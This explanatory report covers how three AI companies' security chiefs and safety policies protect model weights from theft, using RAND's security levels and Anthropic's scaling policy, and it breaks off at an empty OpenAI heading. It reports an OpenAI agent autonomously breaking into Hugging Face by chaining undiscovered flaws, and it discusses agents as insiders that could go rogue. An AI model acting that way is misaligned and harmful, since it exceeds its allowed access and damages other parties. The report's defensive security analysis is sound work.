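# Security chiefs at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the protection of model weights

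## What are model weights, and who has been in charge of guarding them?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI system learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, has billions of them, stored in a file that anyone with enough computers can load and run. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which make those three products, keep the files secret because a criminal gang or foreign intelligence service that copied one would have the model itself. Security people call this unauthorised copying exfiltration.

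At each company, one senior executive is responsible for guarding the model weights, usually the chief information security officer (CISO), who protects the company's systems and data. OpenAI hired its first security employee in 2020, and Anthropic hired its first CISO in 2023. The rest of this report focuses mainly on Jason Clinton and Vitaly Gudanets at Anthropic, Matt Knight and Dane Stuckey at OpenAI, and Vijay Bolina and John "Four" Flynn at Google DeepMind.

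### What a thief gets

Training starts from random numbers and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. That takes thousands of specialised processors, an enormous collection of text and a lot of expertise. Using the finished model takes far less work. The computer passes an input through the numbers and calculates the next fragment of a word.

The research institute RAND (2024) published the study of weight theft that gave the field much of its vocabulary, and its figures show that training a model costs far more than running it. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments. At about four tokens to every three words, a million words cost less than seven dollars. (RAND prints a per-word price a thousand times too high, evidently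 by mistake.) A thief who had the weights could therefore generate nearly twelve trillion words for the price of training GPT-4. These are 2024 prices, and the thief would still need machines to run the model and its architecture, meaning the way the weights fit together. RAND thought an attacker might work out the architecture from the weights.

The thief also escapes the company's control. When a customer uses Claude or ChatGPT, the company can filter requests, watch for abuse and close the account. It can't do any of this with a copy on somebody else's computers, and it can't recall the copy. Models have leaked before. In 2023 Meta's first Llama model, which Meta had meant for approved researchers, turned up online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked too.

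Companies concentrate on protecting weights partly because weights are easier to defend than their other secrets. Many staff need to know a model's architecture, and an engineer can carry it out of the building in their head. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, and few people need to read the whole file. A company can therefore try to limit how fast the weights could leave its systems. At one megabyte a second, a single terabyte takes eleven and a half days to transfer, which gives somebody time to notice. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about this measure, which some thought incredibly useful and others thought ineffective and a serious hindrance to legitimate work.

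Distillation reproduces some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. Someone asks the model a great many questions and trains a new model on the answers. The distiller has to pay for that training and ends up with an imitation. The questions also pass through the company's servers, where staff may notice the pattern. RAND still includes distillation among its 38 routes of attack because it defined its subject as the theft, copying or mimicry of weights.

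Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, has a separate category for illicit distillation. The only case in the report that involved Anthropic's most capable class of models, Fable and Mythos, was a distillation case. Distillation campaigns show that someone wants a model's capabilities, but they are not evidence that its weights have leaked.

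### RAND's five security levels

How much protection model weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND interviewed 32 experts, eight of them senior security staff at leading AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill. It then defined a security level for each class and listed the minimum measures a system at that level would need. Each level includes the measures required at the levels below it.

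| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Multi-party authorisation; software interfaces that make copying hard |
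| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on the rate of output; encryption of weights even while in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

SL3 adds protection against insiders, people with authorised access who could steal or leak the weights. RAND leaves them out of SL2, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. One defence is multi-party authorisation, which prevents any single person from opening access to the weights alone. At SL3, defenders should also assume that the intruder already has something unexpected, such as a zero-day, a software flaw that its maker does not yet know about. They therefore need more independent layers of defence at each level, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight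 at SL5.

SL4 and SL5 both concern hacking and espionage operations that governments run or back. SL4 is meant to withstand operations that a leading institution can carry out more than a hundred times a year, and SL5 the handful to which a top state gives priority. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

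RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. RAND offered the levels as a rough guide and said it did not intend to set a compliance standard. The experts it thanked for contributing to the scale include Clinton and Bolina, two of the executives whose work outsiders now measure against it.

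### The holders of the posts

| Company | Person | Post | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Jason Clinton | First CISO, then deputy CISO | CISO from April 2023; deputy from the second half of 2025 |
| Anthropic | Vitaly Gudanets | CISO | From the second half of 2025 |
| OpenAI | Matt Knight | First security hire and head of security; CISO; vice president of security products | Joined 2020; CISO from September 2024; products role by 2025; announced departure 26 January 2026 |
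| OpenAI | Dane Stuckey | CISO | From October 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Vijay Bolina | CISO | In post in May 2024; had left it by 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | John "Four" Flynn | Vice president, security | From May 2024 |

Gudanets, Stuckey and Flynn are the last known security chiefs, but the evidence for all three is about a year old. Gudanets was appointed in the second half of 2025. Flynn put his name to a Google DeepMind product announcement in October 2025, and Stuckey signed a public statement as OpenAI's CISO that November. This doesn't confirm that any of them still holds the post in December 2026, after a year of heavy turnover among the industry's leaders. Fortune (2026) described a string of departures at OpenAI and reported in August that Demis Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of Google DeepMind.

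### Anthropic

Clinton came to Anthropic after more than a decade at Google. Databricks' conference biography, *Jason Clinton*, lists his last job at Google as head of infrastructure security for the Chrome browser. The work involved defending against "advanced persistent threats", skilled and patient intruders, many of them state-backed, who may remain inside a network for years. Earlier he had worked on ChromeOS and Android Pay. At Anthropic he has been responsible for detection and response, physical security, compliance, security engineering and office IT. He also promotes the security side of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable.

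Gudanets then took over as CISO, and Clinton stayed on as his deputy. Hill reports in *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix* that Gudanets had been CISO of Netflix for nearly four years and had previously spent more than a decade at Google, where he rose to vice president of security engineering. The Stack reported that Anthropic was hiring widely for its security team at the time, including in incident response and cloud security.

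A few dated sources place the handover in the second half of 2025. Cloud Security Alliance's *An Update from the LLM Scaling Laws Frontier* (2025), the record of a talk released on 29 April, still lists Clinton as CISO, as does AI Security Forum's *AI Sec Forum People*, under that year's Las Vegas meeting. The Stack's report on the appointment mentioned flaws in Anthropic's coding tool that the researcher Elad Beber had identified "this year", and those flaws became public in August 2025.

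Lightspeed's *Vitaly Gudanets* seems to contradict all this. It lists him as an operating partner at the venture capital firm, based in Menlo Park, who backs early-stage security companies. He probably did not leave Anthropic for Lightspeed, because the biography goes straight from Netflix to Lightspeed without mentioning Anthropic, and a venture firm would hardly leave out a new partner's time as security chief of one of the best-known companies in the industry. More likely he took the Lightspeed role after Netflix, and the firm either never updated the page or kept him on as a part-time adviser. Axios' *Josh Machiz joins Lightspeed Venture Partners as CMO* (2025) names Anthropic among the companies Lightspeed has backed. The biography doesn't settle whether he holds both roles, but if he does, he guards the secrets of a company in which his other employer has a stake, and that would be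 worth disclosing.

When Anthropic hired Rahul Patil from the payments company Stripe as chief technology officer, it put security among the departments under him. The announcement does not name Gudanets, so it is a reasonable inference, rather than a stated fact, that he reports directly to Patil as CISO.

### OpenAI

Knight joined OpenAI in 2020, when it was a small research laboratory preparing to launch GPT-3, and Storyboard18 (2026) calls him its first security hire. He was head of security by May 2024, when he appeared with Clinton and Bolina in *Securing the Black Box*, a podcast by the venture firm a16z (de la Garza, Knight and colleagues, 2024). That month he also joined OpenAI's new Safety and Security Committee, which was to advise the board on critical decisions. According to a biography from the National Cryptologic Foundation, he also ran privacy and IT engineering, research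 on AI for cyber defence, and a grant programme for outside researchers.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI divided its top security titles in the autumn of 2024. In September, just after chief technology officer Mira Murati announced that she was leaving, chief executive Sam Altman named Knight CISO and said Knight had long been doing the job. Stuckey joined from the data analytics company Palantir in October, also as CISO. According to Security MEA's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI As CISO*, the two men were to share the role. heise online's *From Palantir to OpenAI* reports that Knight remained head of security while Stuckey took the CISO title, and Hill's *OpenAI Appoints New Chief Information Security Officer* also describes Stuckey as working alongside a head of security.

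The account in which Knight shared the title fits the order of events better, since OpenAI had given him the title only weeks before and had no obvious reason to take it back. He may well have kept "head of security" too. Fordham University's *Fireside Chat*, the notice for a 2025 event, lists both titles as past roles and says that he "now serves as VP of security products".

That last detail matters for the other disagreement, about which job Knight held when he left. He announced his departure on 26 January 2026, and Storyboard18 called him vice president and CISO. If the Fordham notice is right, he had already moved from protecting OpenAI to building security tools for its customers, and Storyboard18 used an old title. The notice contains errors (its heading gives Knight's job to the event's moderator), but its text is specific about the change of role, and Stuckey was by then signing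 company statements as CISO. Knight had probably given up day-to-day charge of the weights some time before he resigned.

Stuckey had spent more than ten years at Palantir, over six of them as CISO. Palantir sells heavily to defence and intelligence agencies, so its security chief has to plan for state attackers.

When Altman promoted Knight, he said that Knight would report directly to him. Palazzolo and Efrati later reported in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model* that Altman had given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to focus on raising capital, supply chains and data centres. Stuckey must therefore now report to someone other than the chief executive, unless OpenAI has reversed the change.

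### Google DeepMind

Flynn became vice president at Google DeepMind in May 2024. His predecessor, Bolina, was still using the title of CISO on 6 May, in the podcast by de la Garza and colleagues, so the two may have overlapped. AI Security Forum listed Bolina as the former CISO in 2025. Unlike its two rivals, Google DeepMind is part of a much larger company with its own security organisation, so Flynn guards Gemini's weights inside defences that other people at Google run. It is unclear whom he reports to. If he reported to Hassabis, that ended when Hassabis left.

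Of the six, Flynn has the longest public record of dealing with serious intrusions. He worked at Google on the response to Operation Aurora, an attack the company disclosed in January 2010. Google said that the attack came from China and that the intruders had stolen intellectual property and targeted the email accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The attackers also targeted at least twenty other large companies. RAND uses Aurora as an example of attackers choosing a particular victim and then finding a way in, in this case by phishing selected employees. The attack proved to a generation of Google security staff that a government might target an ordinary commercial company.

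Flynn went on to Facebook and then to Uber, where he was CISO during a breach that became notorious for how the company handled it. In the autumn of 2016 two hackers found a password-like key in code that Uber's engineers kept on GitHub, a site for storing software. They used it to get into Uber's storage on Amazon's cloud service and download backup files with data on 57 million riders and drivers, including some 600,000 American driver's licence numbers. They emailed Uber and demanded money. The company paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which is meant for researchers who report flaws in good faith, and did not tell the public or the people affected until November 2017.

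In February 2018 Flynn testified about the breach before a subcommittee of the US Senate. He said that his team had cut off the intruders' access within a day of confirming it, and that Uber had afterwards tightened its use of GitHub. He conceded that Uber had been wrong not to disclose the breach sooner, and that a bug bounty was the wrong way to deal with people who had taken data and were demanding payment. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer at the time of the breach, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime. Prosecutors did not charge Flynn, who had by then moved to Amazon, his last employer before Google DeepMind.

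The technical side of the Uber case is directly relevant to his current job. The hackers used an exposed credential to reach a second, less well guarded copy of the data, and RAND lists both methods among the ways to steal a model's weights. They needed neither a zero-day nor help from a government.

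## What have the security chiefs said about state attackers?

Clinton has said far more in public about state attackers and model weights than the other leaders have. Flynn talks about state attackers from experience, mostly about how to build a network that can survive an intruder. Knight and Stuckey have said little about espionage and almost nothing about weights, and Gudanets has said even less.

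### Clinton and "that one file"

In December 2023 Clinton told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect "that one file", the weights of Claude. Anthropic then had roughly 300 employees, and he said the file got more of the company's security resources than anything else.

He also thought people misunderstood the reason. They assumed Anthropic was guarding valuable intellectual property, but he was more worried about proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to criminals, terrorist groups or well-resourced states. The distinction affects how much security is enough. A company protecting intellectual property can base its spending on its own estimated losses, but those losses are a poor guide to spending against proliferation, because most of the harm falls on outsiders.

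Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sounded calmer six months later. She said the company's latest model would probably not do great harm in someone else's hands, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report. Her view is compatible with Clinton's if he was preparing for later models.

Clinton described some practical defences at a May 2024 workshop in San Francisco, for which Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI* (2024) lists him as a presenter. He treated Anthropic as a target for states and said it copied the defences of larger technology companies. It ran its models on the big cloud providers' machines because their security was better than a small company could build. He recommended confidential computing as a defence against insiders, including those working for a state. This uses hardware to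 seal off data while a program is working on it, and his example was Amazon's Nitro system. If the seal holds, even the people who administer the machines can't read the weights.

His colleague Keri Warr spoke at the same workshop about limiting how fast data can leave a cluster of machines. Warr argued that a thief gains little from a small part of the weights. According to the Foresight Institute report on the workshop, Warr also argued that the limit need not slow down legitimate work. Some of RAND's experts thought it would slow that work down.

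By 2025 Clinton was worrying about AI agents, models that use tools and take many steps on their own, as a new kind of insider. In a Las Vegas talk that year, which IT Revolution's *Securing the AI-Powered Future* (2025) reproduces in full, he said that agents were starting to look like employees. He expected them to begin with no permissions and gain more as colleagues came to trust them, as employees do, so security teams would have to watch them as they watch staff. This implies, though Clinton did not say so, that a foreign intelligence service might not need to recruit an engineer if it could take control of an agent with the same access.

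He also argued that AI was closing the gap between weak and strong attackers. North Korea was using models in scams in which its operatives get IT jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Clinton imagined a novice with $100 worth of access to a model carrying out an attack as complex as the 2021 ransomware attack that shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel pipeline. This complicates RAND's security levels, because a system built to stop amateurs may face much more capable attacks if a model supplies the skill they lack.

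Clinton thought companies were deploying agents too quickly to prevent every failure, so security teams had a better chance of detecting bad behaviour and responding to it. Detection and response are not enough to protect weights without a limit like Warr's to slow copying.

Clinton, by then deputy CISO, gave a keynote in San Francisco in June 2026 on what he called the "permanent defender advantage". Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that he cited attackers affiliated with the Chinese state, who had allegedly used AI models in intrusions against institutions in Southeast Asia. He also discussed Anthropic's Mythos, which had become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws as a side effect of being trained to write code. Software companies could use models like it to find flaws in their products before release, leaving attackers with little to exploit.

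According to the abstract, published by the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), that world is two to five years away and depends entirely on keeping the weights secure. If they leak, "the advantage inverts overnight." Clinton had feared in 2023 that a thief would gain a dangerous capability, and by 2026 he also feared that defenders would lose their lead.

### How his forecasts turned out

In his 2023 interview with VentureBeat, Clinton predicted that within "a year, maybe two", everybody would be installing fixes for software flaws every day, because attackers would find flaws far more easily than before. Many organisations plan this work around Patch Tuesday, the day each month when Microsoft releases its fixes.

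Clinton was right about the cause. When Anthropic (2026) launched a programme to help defenders that October, it said that finding flaws had become easier than ever. It also conceded that risk had not yet been reduced enough. In at least one part of the industry, repairs had not kept up. In November, Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reported on flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic that connects AI assistants to other systems. The security firm Alt Security said that developers had fixed the five flaws it had made public, but that many of the dozens it had reported privately were still unfixed. This is only one firm's list, but it is hard to reconcile with everybody patching daily, nearly a year after the latest date Clinton had given for that.

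The other forecast concerned AI "virtual employees". In April 2025 Clinton told Axios that they could appear in companies within a year, with their own memories, roles, accounts and passwords (Nolan, 2025, *AI employees with ‘memories’ and company passwords are a year away*). He said that many of the security problems remained unsolved, including how to protect such an employee's accounts and what to do if it went rogue. In the Las Vegas talk he predicted that startups would offer early, rough versions in eight to nine months, and that each AI would have a name and an email account and attend team meetings. He expected the wider economy to feel the effects 18 to 36 months after the talk, so this part of the forecast is not yet due.

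The security part of this forecast has held up well. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Tech.co's *OpenAI Leader*, the agent acted autonomously and chained together previously undiscovered flaws. The account problem was also still unsolved that summer. At the June summit where Clinton spoke, the Linux Foundation was only proposing a system for giving agents verifiable identities.

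It is less clear whether the employees arrived on time. An agent that can work alone for hours has most of the necessary ability, but Clinton predicted agents that would have a login and a place in the team. The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't show that companies had started using such agents.

### Flynn and the lesson of Aurora

About a year after joining Google DeepMind, Flynn told SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations* that he expected all the old threats to continue, listing them as "elite nation state attacks, extortion, IP theft and so on". He was watching how AI would help attackers carry them out. He also thought AI would be a large part of the defence, and mentioned work on tools that find flaws in code and repair them automatically. He did not mention weights, though intellectual property theft presumably includes them.

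He gave a more detailed account of state attackers in October 2025, in a two-part episode of Google DeepMind's podcast. He concluded from Operation Aurora that defenders should assume an attacker is already inside, and should not trust a device merely because of where it is. Security people call the first idea "assume breach" and the broader approach "zero trust".

Companies traditionally defended the edge of their network. A computer in the office, or connected to it remotely, was trusted and could reach most internal systems. A single successful phishing attack defeats this arrangement, because the intruder can take over one employee's machine and use its access to reach more valuable systems.

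Under zero trust, a computer doesn't get access just because it is in the office. When an engineer tries to open a system that holds model weights, the system checks who the engineer is, whether the laptop belongs to the company and has current security updates, and whether the engineer's job requires access. The next system the engineer opens runs the same checks, and each system keeps a record. An intruder who has taken over someone's laptop can still do whatever that person could do from it, but can't move freely through the rest of the network.

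A device check might well have stopped the intruders in the Uber breach, who had a valid key but were using their own computers. It would do much less against an insider who has a company laptop and a good reason to use the weights. To guard against that insider, a company needs multi-party authorisation or hardware that keeps the weights sealed. RAND's SL5 also calls for a completely isolated network. This is compatible with zero trust, even though zero trust gives no weight to location, because isolation leaves an attacker fewer ways in and zero trust limits the damage when one of them works.

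Clinton reasons similarly. In Las Vegas he described security as an onion whose layers an attacker moves through towards the crown jewels, and in June 2026 he urged organisations to adopt zero trust faster. Both men worked at Google for years, Flynn during Aurora, so their opinions are not quite independent. But Anthropic's October announcement provides other evidence for the premise. It describes state-sponsored attackers spending years gaining footholds in critical infrastructure so that they could later disrupt it.

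### Knight, Stuckey and Gudanets

Knight's clearest public remarks on espionage appeared in the New York Times in July 2024. The newspaper had revealed that a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023, and that some staff feared China could do the same. American and Californian law prevents OpenAI from rejecting job applicants because of their nationality. Knight defended hiring widely, saying the company needed "the best and brightest minds". He acknowledged that this brought risks and said "we need to figure those out." He added that OpenAI had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. The Star does not quote him on weights or on how the company screens its staff.

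Most of his other appearances were about different subjects. De la Garza and colleagues describe the podcast he recorded with Clinton and Bolina in May 2024 as covering the misuse of models by states, which is a separate problem from the theft of weights. In 2025 he was due to speak at Fordham University about how models such as GPT-4o and o3 had become useful to security teams.

OpenAI as a company has been more forthcoming. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) discusses the theft of weights at length and warns of sophisticated attackers with strategic aims. Knight was head of security when it appeared, three days before the podcast, and he may have written some of it, but it names only OpenAI as author. The company, not Knight, also announced in October 2024 that a suspected China-based group, SweetSpecter, had tried to install malware on its employees' computers.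 Fortune (2024) reports that the attackers posed as ChatGPT users with a support request, and that the malware could have taken screenshots and copied data out. OpenAI said its filters had stopped the messages before they reached staff's corporate email.

There is even less on record from Stuckey. Heise online reported that when he joined OpenAI in October 2024, he wrote on X that the company had to meet "the highest standards of compliance, trust and security". SiliconANGLE (2025) lists his appointment among the steps OpenAI took to protect its technology from spies, but that is evidence of what the company hired him to do, not of what he thinks. When Gudanets took over from Clinton, he wrote on LinkedIn that he would "protect our cutting-edge research". The Stack quotes the post, which mentions neither states nor weights.

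How much the security chiefs talk is a poor guide to how their companies' defences compare. Security staff have good reasons not to describe their defences, and Anthropic, which presents itself as the cautious company, has good reasons to advertise its concern. The leaders who speak agree that AI will help defenders. All three companies develop AI security tools, so the leaders have an interest in believing this, though it may still be true. In these statements, none of them reports that a state has stolen a model's weights.

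### Do open models make secrecy pointless?

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. VentureBeat put Clinton's concerns to people who favour this, and they raised two separate objections.

William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, thought it was "too late" to worry about leaks, because people knew how to train models, the open-source community was catching up quickly, and plenty of weights were already free. Nicolas Patry, an engineer at Hugging Face, thought secrecy was harmful and that security usually comes from openness, because anyone can inspect an open system, while a secret one is safe only until somebody works it out. In a Stanford policy brief, Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and others found little evidence that open models add any risk to what closed models and existing technology already pose.

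Patry's argument works better for ordinary software than for weights. A programmer who reads open code can spot a flaw and publish a fix. A model's billions of weights are much harder to inspect, and the developer can't force a fix on copies that people have already downloaded. Heather Frase of Georgetown University also pointed out that flawed open software mostly hurts the people who install it, while a misused model hurts the people its user chooses to target.

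Clinton partly agreed with Falcon. He accepted that open models at the time did not pose the biggest risks, and said it therefore made sense for governments to regulate the most advanced models first. RAND's Sella Nevo was not worried about current models either, but he thought it plausible that models would matter greatly to national security within two years, and he did not believe companies were on track to protect them.

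That reply depended on open models staying well behind, but the gap is uncomfortably small. In June 2026 Clinton estimated that they were seven to ten months behind in advanced cyber skills. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has warned that attackers will use open models for persistent attacks, and that defenders will need much better models to hold them off. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells such models. A 2026 episode of the podcast ChinaTalk discussed how states will train open models such as the Chinese GLM and Kimi further and turn them into cyber weapons, though it also covered why AI had so far favoured defenders.

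Falcon was therefore right that secrecy can't keep a capability scarce for long. By Clinton's figures, attackers would have open models as good as Mythos for one to four and a half years before developers stopped shipping software with security flaws. Clinton's "permanent" advantage for defenders makes sense only if they always have a newer model, and the companies must then protect each new one.

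Falcon was wrong to conclude that there was nothing left worth stealing. A state that steals the weights of the best closed model doesn't have to wait most of a year to download a comparable open one, and it gets them while defenders are still using the same model to find and fix their flaws. The theft would be worth more if open models never caught up, but seven to ten months is a long time for an intelligence service to have a list of unfixed flaws.

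## What have the companies promised about protecting weights?

All three companies have published safety frameworks that cover the security of weights. None of the frameworks contains an unconditional promise to keep out a leading state's hackers. Anthropic came closest, but in February 2026 it turned its planned standard against theft by states into a recommendation for the whole industry.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

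Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, five months after Clinton arrived. The policy set AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs, and matched each degree of danger with a set of precautions (Anthropic, 2023). Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was at ASL-2 and needed protection only against opportunistic attackers. A model that substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe would be at ASL-3. At that level, non-state attackers should be unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights, and states should be unable to do it "without significant expense".

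Anthropic said that if its models became too capable for its security measures, it would stop training more capable ones until security caught up. It added in a footnote that it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk even if other companies' models did.

In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote the policy so that ASL-3 described the result its security had to achieve and left the choice of measures open. It published a separate list of the controls it planned, which is still on the policy's web page, labelled "non-binding descriptions" (Anthropic, 2026). Under the plan, nobody would have standing access to the weights. To get temporary access, an employee would have to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a colleague's approval. Researchers would get tools that let them work without handling the weights directly. Security staff would plant decoy weights,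 since anyone who opens them is probably an intruder. They would also sweep the offices for listening devices and stage break-ins to test the building's security.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company dropped this promise in March 2025 because dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat groups. Two months later it released its first model under ASL-3, when ASL-4 was still little more than an outline.

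### The ASL-3 Security Standard

That model was Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model needed ASL-3. The standard requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

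Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets a standard for protecting model weights against political hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies, state programmes that target many victims, and employees without access to the systems that process the weights. The standard excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the skill to use zero-days, and any insider who has or can request access to those systems.

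Anthropic said it left out the strongest attackers because the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This is plausible for a state weapons programme that already employs good chemists and biologists. It is less convincing if the state wants the model for hacking or passes the weights to someone else, which is the proliferation that Clinton worried about.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking ability, though the company promised to keep assessing it. None of the four thresholds in version 3.4 is about hacking either. Yet in June 2026 Clinton warned that a leak of weights would give attackers the advantage in cybersecurity. Anthropic's most capable models get ASL-3 protection because they could help someone make weapons, but the policy doesn't base security requirements on how good a model is at breaking into computers.

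Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company tried to meet the standard. Anthropic added more than 100 controls, including the two-person approval it had planned in 2024. It stopped unapproved programs from running on staff computers and required cloud partners that host its models to match its controls. In its policy, the company had expected that 5 to 10 per cent of employees would have to work on security, and the actual figure was 5.2 per cent. Outside auditors had reviewed the initial design and suggested important improvements.

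### How a slow connection protects a large file

Anthropic thought the limit on outgoing data, which Warr had discussed in 2024, was more experimental than the other new controls.

Anthropic treats the size of its models as confidential, so this illustration uses a one-terabyte file, which contains eight trillion bits. An intruder copying it at one gigabit per second, the speed of a good office connection, would need 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At one megabit per second, copying it would take eight million seconds, or about 93 days.

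Customers would hardly notice a low limit on outgoing text alone, since a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. At roughly four characters per word fragment, one megabit per second can carry about 30,000 fragments a second. Other legitimate traffic is much larger, including research data and copies of the weights being sent to another data centre. Before a company can set a low limit, it has to find all of these flows and decide which to allow. Anthropic said that doing so had already made it better at detecting intruders.

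A thief can halve the copying time by storing each number in the weights with half as many bits, though this usually lowers the model's quality. Someone who can walk out with a disk doesn't need the network. In May 2025, Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to lower them until a thief would find it very difficult to finish copying before being caught. It thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

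### What changed in version 3.0

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy included a standard for defending against states. Under version 2.2, any model that could dramatically speed up AI development would need at least ASL-4 security, which would protect its weights from "state-level adversaries". If Anthropic fell short of the lower ASL-3 standard, it would have to pause the training of comparable models and, as a last resort, delete weights it could not protect. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, also describes the old rule as a commitment to pause.

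Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, replaced this with two columns, one for what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do and one for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." They include security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. In its own column, Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they are and to research better ones.

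Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but its tests turned out to be too ambiguous. A model could pass every quick test of biological knowledge without anyone being able to show that it was dangerous in practice. Governments had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. If Anthropic stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

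It also argued that one company might be unable to build the strongest defences alone, and cited RAND's view that SL5 was not yet possible. RAND's view supports the change less than it seems to, because Anthropic itself recommends SL4.

The argument from competition is better. When several companies have models of similar ability, a state can steal from whichever has the weakest security, so expensive protection at one company benefits everybody else less. But every company can use this argument to justify waiting for the others, and it closely resembles the excuse Anthropic rejected in its 2023 footnote.

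Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. The first is when Anthropic is clearly ahead and can't make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The second is when all its relevant competitors have strong protections and its own are worse. Neither promise applies if several companies are closely matched and one of them has poor security, which seems the most likely situation.

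The new policy does make Anthropic disclose more. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report on whether its models have crossed the thresholds and whether its safeguards match its recommendations to the industry. If Anthropic carries on mainly because other companies' models are just as risky, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the report. Outside experts have to review a report only if it covers a model past the AI research threshold and leaves out so much that readers can't judge it. The trust can also ask for a review.

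### The Roadmap and the delayed training run

Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that Anthropic grades in public but does not treat as firm commitments. In the October 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) lists these goals for security:

| Goal | Target | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | In progress; data centre and platform security added |
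| Keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for spies, rogue staff and misbehaving models | 1 January 2027 | In progress |
| Test how the company could work under extreme security | 30 September 2026, moved from 15 May | "Broadly achieved", without matching physical security |
| Build a prototype that checks which weights produced an answer | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |

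The experiment with extreme security is the most relevant to state attackers. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that in May the company postponed it to work on the general improvements, and doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much such security would reduce productivity, and said it would soon run some models in isolated environments. That is quick progress on a measure that RAND reserves for SL5, although an isolated network without guards and locks is only part of the protection needed. The check on answers defends against someone secretly altering a model, but does not stop a thief from copying it.

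Anthropic recommends SL4 at several points, including when models can automate the work of top research teams. It thinks its own models could do this as early as the start of 2027, months before its July 2027 deadline for the general improvements. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by the time such models arrive, but if they arrive that early, it could miss the biggest security goal.

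In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws to slow AI development and described steps that Anthropic had already taken by itself (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym 2026) reproduces his paragraph on security.

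Anthropic had therefore judged its own security too weak for its next model. It delayed training, although nine months earlier it had given up most of its duty to do so. Amodei did not say in that paragraph what the higher standard was, so an outsider could not tell in January whether Anthropic had met it. He said that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic will seldom have the clear lead that would oblige it to delay again.

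### OpenAI

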